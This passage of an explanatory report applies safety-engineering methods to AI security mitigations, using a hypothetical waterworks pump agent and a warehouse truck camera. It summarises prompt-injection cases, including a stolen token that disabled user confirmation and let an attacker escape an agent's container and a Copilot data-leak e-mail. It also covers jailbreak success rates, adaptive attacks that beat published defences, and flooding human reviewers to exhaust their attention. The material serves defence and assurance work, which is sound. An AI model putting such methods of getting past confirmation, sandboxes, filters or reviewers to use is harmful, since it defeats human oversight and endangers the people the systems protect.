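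An ordinary security weakness can also be the common cause that defeats several mitigations. In one of MITRE's case studies, a researcher used a malicious link to steal an access token for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The token let the researcher switch off user confirmation and escape the container meant to isolate the agent. User confirmation and container isolation are separate mitigations (M0029 and M0032), but here both depended on the same token. Regulators of physical plant are familiar with this issue. *ICT security and independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2023) examines, for Norway's petroleum regulator, whether future technical solutions will make the regulator's requirements for independent systems harder to meet.

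An attacker can defeat layers of defence one at a time, even if they share no weakness. In another MITRE case study, researchers sent an e-mail that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose company data. The attack got past defences against planted instructions, as well as link removal and restrictions on which sites a page may contact. A designer might reasonably have expected these different mechanisms to fail for different reasons.

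### Why an attacker undermines a fixed failure rate

A relief valve's probability of failure on demand is meaningful because the water pressure isn't chosen to exploit the valve's weaknesses. An attacker can raise both the demand rate, by trying more often, and the probability of failure on demand, by choosing inputs on which the mitigation is weak.

Trying more often is enough to make a strong-looking layer weak. If each independent try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

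1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

and after 300 tries it is 95 per cent. The 50 hostile inputs a year were an assumption about the attacker's patience. Sending 5,000 e-mails instead costs almost nothing, and raises the independent estimate from 0.05 dangerous commands a year to 5.

An adaptive attacker is more likely to succeed than one whose attempts are independent, because each refusal gives some information about what to change. After a success, the attacker can resend the same message and a deterministic filter will let it through every time, so the layer's failure probability for that message is now 1.

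A mitigation's measured failure rate can depend heavily on the attacker. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a search procedure that knew about the defences succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts against an undefended model. A guard classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, cut this to 3 per cent. But a language model that rewrote its own prompts got through the same classifier 19 per cent of the time, with a thirtieth of the search budget. An engineer who had recorded a 3 per cent failure rate would have been wrong by a factor of six. Another safeguard blocked every prompt of one kind and none of another.

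They also found that combining single-layer results underestimated how much got through the whole stack, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The models were small and fairly old, so the percentages don't transfer to a current agent. The dependence on the attacker is more likely to apply, because it follows from what each safeguard checks.

The pressure limit, by contrast, rejects any command above 6 bar, however the e-mail behind it is worded. A thousand cleverly written e-mails that all lead to a command for 9 bar will all fail. The limit fails when it is in a bad state, for instance after a technician has widened it for maintenance. It is in the same state for all of a hundred commands sent within one minute, so the 63 per cent calculation doesn't apply to them. But an attacker who sends a command every hour for a year will find almost any gap that lasts an afternoon. The waterworks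 can shorten those gaps by testing the limit and controlling access to it.

### Can human approval be a barrier?

An operator who must approve each set-point change is at least a different kind of layer from a language model, but whether the approval is independent depends on what the operator sees. The agent's description, such as "Restore normal pressure at pump 3", may repeat the attacker's false claim. Values taken from the command itself, such as "pump 3: 5 bar to 9 bar", let the operator notice a dangerous change. M0029 allows audit agents to assist the human approver. If the waterworks builds its audit agent on the same model as the pump agent, both could fail from a common cause, and a reassuring note from the audit agent could lead the operator to approve a harmful change.

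The position of the approval step matters too. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) allows developers to put it either in the receiving system or in the agent's own tool. An attacker who gains control of the agent's configuration, as in the OpenClaw case, could remove an approval step in the tool but not necessarily one in the receiving system.

Frequent requests also tire reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. In an eight-hour shift with no other duties, the second reviewer has less than a minute for each action. The paper treats attention as a budget, which an attacker can deliberately exhaust. Flooding the reviewer with harmless requests makes this layer more likely to fail when the attacker sends the harmful one.

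*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, and that Microsoft argued for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the decline in reviewers' attention can go unnoticed long before a failure, so a year without an incident is poor evidence that anyone is reading the requests.

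None of these publications gives a failure rate that the waterworks could copy into its calculation. According to the Health and Safety Laboratory's slides, IEC 61511, a standard used in the chemical industry, also gives little or no help on how to include human factors in LOPA.

Yang's data show how much a judge's miss rate can depend on the missing number, which is how often the human wrongly approves an action. One judge, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate would be 1.4 per cent, the lowest in the group, if the human stopped all 47, and 9.8 per cent if the human stopped none. If the human wrongly approved half of them, it would be 5.6 per cent.

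A waterworks that wants credit for human approval therefore needs its own evidence that approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, and blocking those proposals before they can take effect. If approval has become a formality, the paper treats the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from approving. An operator who asked the agent for a change and wants to go home benefits from approving it.

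### No credit or bounded credit?

Some engineers would give model-based layers no number at all. They argue that a probability of failure on demand describes a device facing a stable set of demands, and an attacker's demands aren't stable. Nigam and colleagues' objection to mixing attacks into random-fault calculations applies here. Yang also warns that deployers facing an adaptive attacker can't treat a score near two layers as protection. People tend to keep using a number in a hazard log after its assumptions no longer hold, and after a few months a reader can't tell from "0.1" alone whether it came from a valve test or from a filter test against last year's attacks.

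One argument for giving such layers some credit is that otherwise the calculation gives the waterworks no reason to prefer a guard that stops most attacks to one that stops none. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer still helps if it blocks anything the first lets through, although correlation between the two reduces the gain. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually needs several layers because no single technique guarantees it. LOPA can already account for a useful but doubtful layer by capping its credit, as IEC 61511 does for control systems.

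The choice can affect whether a design passes. Suppose the pressure limit fails once in ten demands, a relief valve fails once in a hundred, and the waterworks will accept at most 0.01 burst mains a year from this cause.

| Credit for the three language models | Calculation | Burst mains a year | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.05 | No |
| One factor of 10 for all three together | 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.005 | Yes |
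| A factor of 10 for each | 50 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.00005 | Yes |

Nothing in the evidence on correlated judges supports the last row's figure of one burst in 20,000 years. The middle row is defensible only under written assumptions about the model versions, the kind of attacker, how many tries the attacker gets before someone locks them out, and when the credit expires. The lockout has to be enforced, because without it the number of tries has no limit.

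For a hazard that can kill, it is safer to meet the target with no credit for the language models and keep them as extra protection. Here that would require reducing the combined failure probability of the limit and the valve by a factor of five, perhaps with a separate pressure switch that cuts the pump's power. The case for bounded credit is much stronger when the cause is the agent's own unit error. Nobody is searching for requests that trigger that error, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests may still hold next month, provided the checking model doesn't confuse the same units.

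## How is a mitigation verified?

The failure rates in the waterworks' calculation have to come from tests. For each control, an engineer needs to find out whether it is present, whether it operates as specified, and whether it stops the attack.

The filter that checks the waterworks' incoming mail for hidden instructions is present if every message that can reach the agent passes through it, including attachments and forwarded maintenance notes. It operates as specified if, for example, it holds a known test message within two seconds and alerts an operator. It is effective if it also holds messages from someone who is trying to get past it. An engineer with a network diagram and a login can establish in an afternoon whether the filter is present. Testing whether it is effective may take weeks, and the result may be out of date within a year.

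"Verified" can mean that a mitigation is present, that it is working, or that it stops an attack. The sandbox around Anthropic's coding agent was present and working, but it didn't stop the attack.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction in SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing security controls. NIST tells assessors to determine to what extent controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome.

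### From an ATLAS technique to an assessor's question

ATLAS entries have no pass criteria. Control standards supply some, at least for checking that a control is present and operating. The best known is NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from which US federal agencies select. Each control has an identifier and a statement of what the organisation must do, often with blanks for values such as how often to scan for weaknesses. SP 800-53A breaks each control into statements that an assessor can judge true or false by examining documents, interviewing people and testing mechanisms.

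MITRE has published a bridge from ATLAS to these controls. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, list threats to AI systems, match most of them to ATLAS techniques, and select 100 NIST controls that matter for such systems. The waterworks' hostile e-mail goes through the process like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0051, prompt injection |
| Concern in SAFE-AI | Indirect prompt injection: the AI component takes in a malicious instruction from another source during normal operation |
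| NIST controls | AC-06 least privilege; AU-06 review of audit records; CM-05 limits on who can make changes; SI-03 protection against malicious code; SI-04 monitoring; SI-10 input validation |
| Interview question for AC-06 | What keeps language models from having excessive autonomy, and limits them to the information they need? |
| Expected answer | A list of processes, procedures and permissions, with blanks to fill in |
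| Assessment point in SP 800-53A | Users, and processes acting for them, have only the access that their assigned tasks require |
| Residual risk in SAFE-AI | Instructions can arrive from any uncontrolled source, so the controls can only do so much |

This improves on a line of advice because an assessor can print the agent's permissions, compare them with its job description and strike out the ones it doesn't need. It also has a row for residual risk, which ATLAS has no field for, although the entry is prose rather than a number.

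Tracing the mitigation to AC-06 still doesn't produce a requirement for the pump. AC-06, like ATLAS's entry on agent permissions (M0026), lets the agent keep the access its job requires. An agent that can command a pressure of 9 bar may therefore satisfy AC-06, unless its job definition includes the pressure limits.

The interview questions have a similar limit. For penetration testing (CA-08), Kressel and colleagues have the assessor ask how often testers attack the system and how much of it they cover. The sample answer gives a frequency and a scope. The waterworks could answer "every quarter, the whole agent" even if the testers got in every time. The questions supplement an assessment plan and aren't meant to replace its testing, but an engineer who copies only the answers into a hazard log will have evidence that the work was done but not that it had any effect.

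SAFE-AI's controls fit the truck less well. For inputs crafted to fool a model, SAFE-AI recommends monitoring accounts for unusual use, detecting unsanctioned information and validating inputs. Account monitoring doesn't apply to a person wearing a printed pattern, who has no account, and the camera's image of the pattern would pass input validation. The entry on physical breaches mentions patterns placed in front of sensors, but its only assigned control is SR-09 (tamper resistance and detection). SAFE-AI is a security framework for government IT and excludes reliability from its scope.

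### Three standards and a sample from each

NIST also plans to publish overlays for several kinds of AI. An overlay is a set of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In an outline dated January, NIST (2026) moved the first draft to the third quarter (April to June) and the final versions to 2027.

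The draft seems to be late. On 20 October 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest document. The page now calls the project COSIS instead of COSAiS because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The outline gives 11 worked examples of adapted controls. Ten of them only add explanatory text. In the other, RA-05 on vulnerability scanning, NIST also fills in the blank for when to scan, which is when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to risk. The two use cases are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants, so neither involves an AI system that moves machinery. The waterworks' agent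 belongs to a later volume on agents.

OWASP is further along, having released version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. OWASP intends every requirement to be testable and sorts them into three levels. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and safety-critical AI, so it would apply to both the truck and the waterworks. An accompanying wiki lists suggested audit steps and evidence for each requirement and describes how mature the available tools are. On 2 September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents.

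ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal, grouped under 13 principles, and assigns duties to developers, operators and others.

| Standard | Sample requirement | What the safety engineer still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| NIST overlay outline | Scan for vulnerabilities at deployment and after significant model changes | Which weaknesses matter to the hazard, and what counts as a significant change |
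| OWASP AISVS 1.0, C9.4.3 | "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" | The schedule, and a reason why it is short enough |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers shall ensure that released models and systems have undergone testing in a security assessment | The attacks to test, and the result that counts as a pass |

An auditor could check all three samples without attacking the system. They are well suited to checking that a mitigation is present and operating. A few requirements go further. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a copy of the AISVS chapter on robustness from a Japanese translation project, contains a level 3 requirement for tests with attacks "specifically designed to defeat the deployed defenses". These tests are meant to confirm that robustness hasn't measurably fallen from one release to the next. A camera model would therefore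 pass if it missed 40 per cent of people wearing hostile patterns in both releases.

NIST allows for an absolute limit. In its example for quality metrics (SA-15(01)), organisations aren't expected to deploy a model that fails the metrics they have set. The truck's manufacturer could use its limit of one miss in 100 approaches as one of those metrics.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against a defence and counts how many get through. It takes little effort to run and repeat, so it is useful for checking that an update broke nothing. In an adaptive test, the testers study the defence, design attacks against it, look at what failed and try again.

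Adaptive testing is closer to what a serious attacker would do. MITRE points out that attackers can search published research on a model's weaknesses and may find working attack code there. If the truck's manufacturer names the defence protecting its camera model in a brochure, an attacker can search for research on that defence.

The difference has decided the fate of many published defences, and one of them is still in ATLAS.

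### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015 to protect image classifiers from small adversarial changes to an image. They train one network in the usual way, then train a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities ("94 per cent a 7, 5 per cent a 1") instead of the bare labels. They expected the second network's output to change less in response to small changes in its input.

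On handwritten digits, an existing attack succeeded about 96 per cent of the time against the ordinary network and less than 0.5 per cent of the time against the distilled one. On small colour photographs, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from about 88 to about 5 per cent.

In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that distilled networks resisted targeted attacks no better than unprotected ones. Their fuller paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), reports new attacks that succeeded 100 per cent of the time on both kinds of network. Distillation had cut the older attack's success rate to 0.5 per cent by disrupting its calculations, but just as many images could still fool the network.

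In July 2026, MITRE still named distillation as a way to harden models in ATLAS entry M0003, about ten years after Carlini and Wagner first published a result that broke it. Suppose the truck's manufacturer follows the entry and distils its camera model. The training records prove that the control is present, and it operates as specified because the second network reproduces the first one's probabilities. An auditor who checked only presence and operation would approve the defence even though it is known to be broken.

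Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs, is also listed under M0003 and has a better record. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's calculations, as distillation had, and the researchers got past six of those completely and one partly. The best-known adversarial training method was among the other two, and it held up roughly as its developers had claimed. When the attacker could make only very small changes to each image, the model still classified about 47 per cent of small photographs correctly. M0003 therefore covers both a defence that failed outright and one that works about half the time under that limit.

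By 2020, researchers knew they were supposed to test defences adaptively. Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they picked from leading conferences, even though most of the developers had tried to test this way. Describing a test as "adaptive" is therefore not enough. Readers also need to know what the testers knew about the defence, how long they worked, and whether they changed their approach when the first one failed.

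Most of this history concerns small changes to digital images. Attacking with a printed pattern in a warehouse is harder because the attacker can't control the light or the angle, but easier because the pattern doesn't have to be subtle. The failures and the partial success therefore don't provide a percentage that applies to the truck.

### Defences for language models

Defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) covers 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Some of the defences change the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers'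 adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In a contest the researchers ran, more than 500 human participants collectively beat every defence they faced.

This is a strong reason not to quote the supplier's figure for the mail filter. In practice, a filter may fail less often than nine times in ten, because the researchers had far more computing power and patience than most people who send hostile e-mails. A filter that takes an attacker a week to get past may still be worth having.

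Newer results show that the success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. In February 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a report called a system card. In a restricted coding environment, no prompt injection succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

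The same model therefore had failure rates from 0 to 78.6 per cent in one document. The waterworks would need to know which test environment resembles that of an agent that reads e-mail and commands pumps, and possibly none does. The safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded more than half the time.

The 78.6 per cent is also lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. With a 17.8 per cent chance of success each time, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Some test scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

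The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one in one model, but more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

In February 2026 the institute described an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that had previously withstood thousands of hours of human attack. The method set off many of the filters' alarms while searching for them. A defender who counts alarms per account could use this to lock the attacker out, but would gain little from it by judging each message separately. At the waterworks, a rule that blocks a sender after three held messages might add more protection than a better filter, provided the attacker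 can't easily switch to a new address.

A mitigation's success rate should come with a statement of how much time and access the testers had. "Testers with a copy of the filter got the first message through after three hours" is more useful to an engineer than "99 per cent effective", because the engineer can compare three hours with how long an attacker might keep trying.

### Guarantees that come from structure

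Some defences work without recognising an attack. For these, an engineer can show from the design that every attack in a class, however clever, must fail as long as certain assumptions hold. Verifying the defence then means checking those assumptions.

For the camera model, the nearest thing is certified robustness. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, a classifier looks at many copies of an image with random noise added and gives the most common answer. If it answers "person" for at least a share *p* of noisy copies, and *p* is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

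*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

That proof covers only very small changes. Suppose a printed pattern fills 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, or 7,500 values. Spread evenly, a total change of 0.58 lets each value move by 0.58/√7500 = 0.0067, which is less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A pattern on a shirt can turn black pixels white, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

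Other certificates cover patches. PatchCleanser (2022), a method from Princeton University, guaranteed the correct answer for 62.1 per cent of images in a standard test, whatever an attacker put in one square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. At a distance of 4.1 m, a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view and a 4:3 image covers about 16.8 square metres. The 40 by 40 cm pattern in the truck's requirement would fill just under 1 per cent of that area. It would exceed 2 per cent of the image once the truck was within about 2.8 m, when it should already be braking.

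So a patch certificate could fit the truck's hazard, but it has considerable drawbacks. It guarantees nothing for the other 37.9 per cent of images. PatchCleanser identifies the main object in an image, whereas the truck has to detect people anywhere in a scene. A guarantee against one patch doesn't cover an attacker who uses two. The method also has to run the model many times for each image, and the truck has only 0.3 seconds to measure, decide and reach full braking.

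Permission limits give a simpler guarantee. The pump controller's limit stops every out-of-range command from reaching the pump, as long as commands have no other route there and nobody has changed the limit. An engineer can check both conditions. However, the controller will occasionally refuse a legitimate command.

A third approach separates untrusted data from tool use. In CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich (2025), one language model turns the user's request into a short program without access to outside text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the outside text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

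At the waterworks, an operator might ask the agent to file the supplier's latest notice. The program would contain only steps for finding and filing a document, so an instruction hidden in the notice could not make it change a pump. If the operator instead asks the agent to apply the pressure given in the notice, an attacker can supply a false pressure without hiding any instruction. A rule that no set point may come from an e-mail would stop this, but the operator would then have to type the number.

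With CaMeL's guarantee in force, an agent completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. That loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee, but a waterworks whose agent mainly acts on suppliers' e-mails might lose much more. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them correct.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Structure covers only part of a system, so engineers still need to interpret test results. Suppose testers send the mail filter 300 hostile messages and it holds every one. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

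*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994

If a large number of trials *n* produces no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 300 trials, this bound is about 1 per cent, because if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in 20.

| Test | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
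| 50 trials | 0 | 5.8% |
| 300 trials | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 trials | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 trials | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 trials | 4 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 trials | 10 | 1.7% |

The last row is a problem for the truck. Its camera model must miss a person in no more than 1 of 100 approaches, but the pass criterion of no more than 10 misses in 1,000 was too loose to verify that limit. Ten misses are consistent with a true rate of 1.7 per cent, and a model that misses 1.5 per cent of the time would pass about one test in eight. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent, the manufacturer can allow only 4 misses in 1,000.

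The stricter criterion also has a drawback, because a model with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the allowed rate, would fail it more often than not. A model would need a rate of about 0.2 per cent to pass 19 times in 20. A manufacturer that can't build such a model could run more approaches, since a larger test distinguishes good models from bad ones more reliably.

The first row applies to the truck's braking test, in which it had to stop short of a dummy in all 50 runs at each load. Fifty successes alone are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 17. But brakes behave more consistently than filters, and the testers can measure the distance between the truck and the dummy after each stop. If every stop leaves between 0.9 and 1.0 m, and the minimum allowed is 0.5 m, those measurements are much stronger evidence of reliability than the 50 passes alone.

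All these bounds assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 messages are 10 attacks, each in 30 slightly different wordings. If the filter detects one version of an attack, it will probably detect the other 29, so the test is closer to 10 trials than to 300. The bound for 10 trials without a failure is 26 per cent. Testers should count distinct attacks, or at least report how many there were.

The bounds also hold only for attacks drawn from the same source as the test. A filter that blocked all 300 test messages from a public collection probably fails on fewer than 1 per cent of messages like those in the collection. An adaptive attacker sends different messages, so testing more from the collection wouldn't show how well the filter stops them. Similarly, if Papernot and colleagues had tested a million more images with the old attack, they would have estimated their defence's performance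 against that attack more precisely, but not its performance against a new one.

Even without an adaptive attacker, testing can rarely establish very low failure rates. Suppose the filter alone had to limit dangerous commands to one in 100 years, with 50 hostile messages arriving each year. It could fail on at most 0.01/50 = 0.0002 of those messages. Demonstrating that rate would take about 15,000 independent attacks without a failure, and few test teams could devise that many attacks that really differ.

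### A specimen verification record

The record below covers two of the waterworks' controls. All the results are invented.

| Field | Mail filter | Pressure limit |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Filter 4.2, with its model version recorded for each message | Controller firmware 2.8, settings file of 3 September |
| Mitigation entry | M0020, ATLAS release 2026.07 | M0033, ATLAS release 2026.07 |
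| Requirement | No more than 1 in 100 hostile messages reaches the agent | The pump accepts no set point below 3 or above 6 bar |
| Present? | Yes for e-mail. No for maintenance notes, which reach the agent by another route | Yes, on all three command routes: agent, console and network |
| Operates as specified? | Held 20 of 20 known test messages, the slowest in 1.4 seconds | Tried 0 to 12 bar in steps of 0.1 on each route: rejected all 270 values outside the range, accepted all 93 inside it |
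| Assumed attacker | Has a copy of the filter and can send unlimited e-mail | Controls everything the agent sends, but can't enter the pump house |
| Static test | 0 of 300 distinct attacks got through: below 1.0%, 95% confidence, for attacks from this collection | Not needed: the limit doesn't read messages |
| Adaptive test | Two outside testers, 40 hours. First message through after 3 hours; 11 of 12 attack goals reached | Two outside testers, 16 hours. No command above 6 bar, but a shared maintenance password let them widen the limit |
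| Does it stop the attack? | Not this attacker | Yes, once the password problem is fixed and retested |
| Not covered | Notes, operators' requests, unit errors | Harmful values between 3 and 6 bar; faults in the controller itself |
| Test again | After any change of filter or model, or after 6 months | After any change of firmware, settings or access rights, or after 12 months |

The filter had no failures in the static test, so it would look well verified in a log that recorded only static results. The testers aimed the adaptive test of the limit at the settings and passwords, because rewording the e-mail could not have affected the limit. They found the shared password, which 363 correctly handled commands had not revealed.

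Both controls need retesting even after changes that may look trivial. NIST warns in its outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The filter's model version, recorded with each message, would reveal a change the supplier hadn't announced.

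## How is a mitigation's effectiveness argued in a safety case?

According to the waterworks' verification record, the pressure limit handled 363 test commands correctly. A regulator would still have to work out why that makes a work crew beside a water main safe. Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

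*Security Informed Safety*, by Netkachova and Bloomfield, describes the safety case format used at Adelard, the London consultancy that took part in the golf-cart project. A case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. An unjustified claim counts as an assumption, so readers can see how much of the case the engineers have only asserted.

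### Five claims about the pressure limit

In an invented example, the top claim is that the limit in the pump controller stops hostile text from pushing a pump outside its safe pressure range. The claim assumes an attacker who controls everything the agent sends but can't enter the pump house. It depends on five smaller claims, and each could be false for a specific reason, called a defeater.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
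|---|---|---|
| The requirement addresses the hazard | Calculations that the mains withstand 6 bar and that 3 bar keeps groundwater out | The agent switches between 3 and 6 bar every few seconds, causing surges above 6 bar |
| The control meets the requirement | Tests of 363 commands over three routes | The controller at the pump has different firmware from the one tested |
| It holds against the stated attacker | 16 hours of adaptive testing by two outsiders | A shared maintenance password lets the attacker widen the limit |
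| It stays effective in operation | Monthly readings of the stored limit; records of changes | A firmware update restores the factory range of 0 to 10 bar |
| It adds no unacceptable hazard | Hazard analysis of the limit; a drill with the override key | A flood of invalid commands keeps the controller from processing valid ones |

The first row shows why a test report can't replace the argument. Each command in the surge scenario is within the permitted range, so the limit could pass every test and the main could still burst. The waterworks would also need a requirement that limits how fast a set point may change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it as normal for a case to gain claims and evidence as engineers deal with its defeaters.

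*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example that a tester got the controller to accept 7 bar. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the test log came from a simulator. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but questions the conclusion drawn from it. If the testers sent one command at a time, their results are weak evidence of how the controller would handle a hundred at once. The distinction is useful because the waterworks would have to repair the controller in the first case, repeat the tests in the second and design a new test in the third.

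*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, calls for a systematic search for defeaters. Under this method, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The case for the pressure limit is therefore incomplete until the waterworks replaces the shared password and the testers try again, and a new threat can reopen it later.

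It is easy to dismiss a defeater badly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, underlying assumption and severity of each one, and warns about defeaters that only inflate confidence. A team could list 20 weak objections, answer them all and appear thorough. Suppose the waterworks dismisses the firmware defeater because, according to the supplier's notes, settings survive an update. If the waterworks records that assumption in the log, a technician can check it at the next update.

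### What a catalogue citation supports

The waterworks could add that its limit follows M0033, the ATLAS entry on input and output validation. The citation shows that MITRE recognises this kind of measure for this kind of attack, but that isn't one of the five claims. MITRE's editors don't know how strong the mains are, which firmware the controller runs or who has the maintenance password. A manufacturer that had used defensive distillation on its camera model could cite M0003 just as accurately, although that defence is broken.

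*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes three ways to justify a system's safety, which engineers can combine. They can show that the system behaves as it should, that it complies with accepted standards and guidelines, or that its potential vulnerabilities don't cause a problem. Citing an ATLAS or OWASP mitigation is closest to the compliance argument, but it is weaker than most compliance arguments because a mitigation entry has no pass criterion.

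The catalogue's attack techniques are more useful here, because they can help engineers find defeaters. For example, an engineer who reads that attackers can change an agent's configuration has a reason to ask whether the agent can access the pressure limit's settings.

### Adding an attacker to a safety argument

Adelard's approach begins with an ordinary safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues write down the claims about the system's behaviour, then review how security affects each one. Next they look for security controls that could support the claims, check how those controls affect the design, and repeat the process. Their example is a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump.

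The hazards in the example stay the same, but many of the claims need more support. The description of the environment has to cover who might attack and with what resources. The claim that the device will be safe in future has to allow for attackers who improve while the device's protection stays the same, which may shorten the time the device can remain in use. Evidence also needs protection, since someone could tamper with an analysis tool so that it leaves out its findings. At the waterworks, the laptop that ran the 363 tests would need this protection.

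Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that security considerations are likely to challenge both the effectiveness and the independence of safety barriers. They add that many industrial systems stop when something fails, so an attacker can shut them down fairly easily. This is a defeater of the fifth claim, because anyone can halt the truck by leaving a box in the aisle.

*Security informed safety*, from the UK government's protective security authority (NPSA), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework for a joint safety and security argument, because there was still little guidance on how to structure one twelve years after the Adelard paper.

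Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada tried giving safety and security equal status in an assurance case, then came to question that approach. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* describes the case, which the group published in 2018 for sending software updates to cars and based on one safety standard and one cybersecurity standard. The case was reasonably successful and helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates.

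Their doubts came from noticing that malicious acts can bypass the barriers that engineers build against accidents. If the danger to people comes from those bypasses, engineers might be able to find them by reading the safety argument, without a general security analysis. The group now proposes writing the safety case first, then going through it level by level and marking each assumption, claim and piece of evidence that a malicious act could invalidate.

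Bandur and colleagues use the example of a fast-food coffee cup. The safety case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material and relies on correct storage, with a weekly check. Neither is enough against a poisoner. Bandur and colleagues first add separate security claims about restricted access, vetted staff and tamper-proof packages. They then reject this layout because it duplicates material and makes it harder to see how safety and security affect each other. Their improved version has a single claim that storage protects the cups from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, whether introduced accidentally or maliciously.

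The same exercise works on the pressure limit. A safety case that considers only accidents might claim that technicians restore the limit after maintenance. To cover malice as well, it would claim that nobody can leave the limit widened without a second person noticing. That claim covers both a technician who forgets to restore the limit and an intruder who has the shared password.

The method has had little testing. The coffee cup is a small example, and the group had yet to compare its method with one that treats safety and security as equals. The method could also miss attacks that begin with a leak. The truck's safety argument might not include a claim about secrecy, so a team checking it for weak points might not ask what someone could do with a stolen copy of the camera model. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a claim that the system doesn't reveal information that makes a successful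 attack more likely.

### Evidence for a camera model

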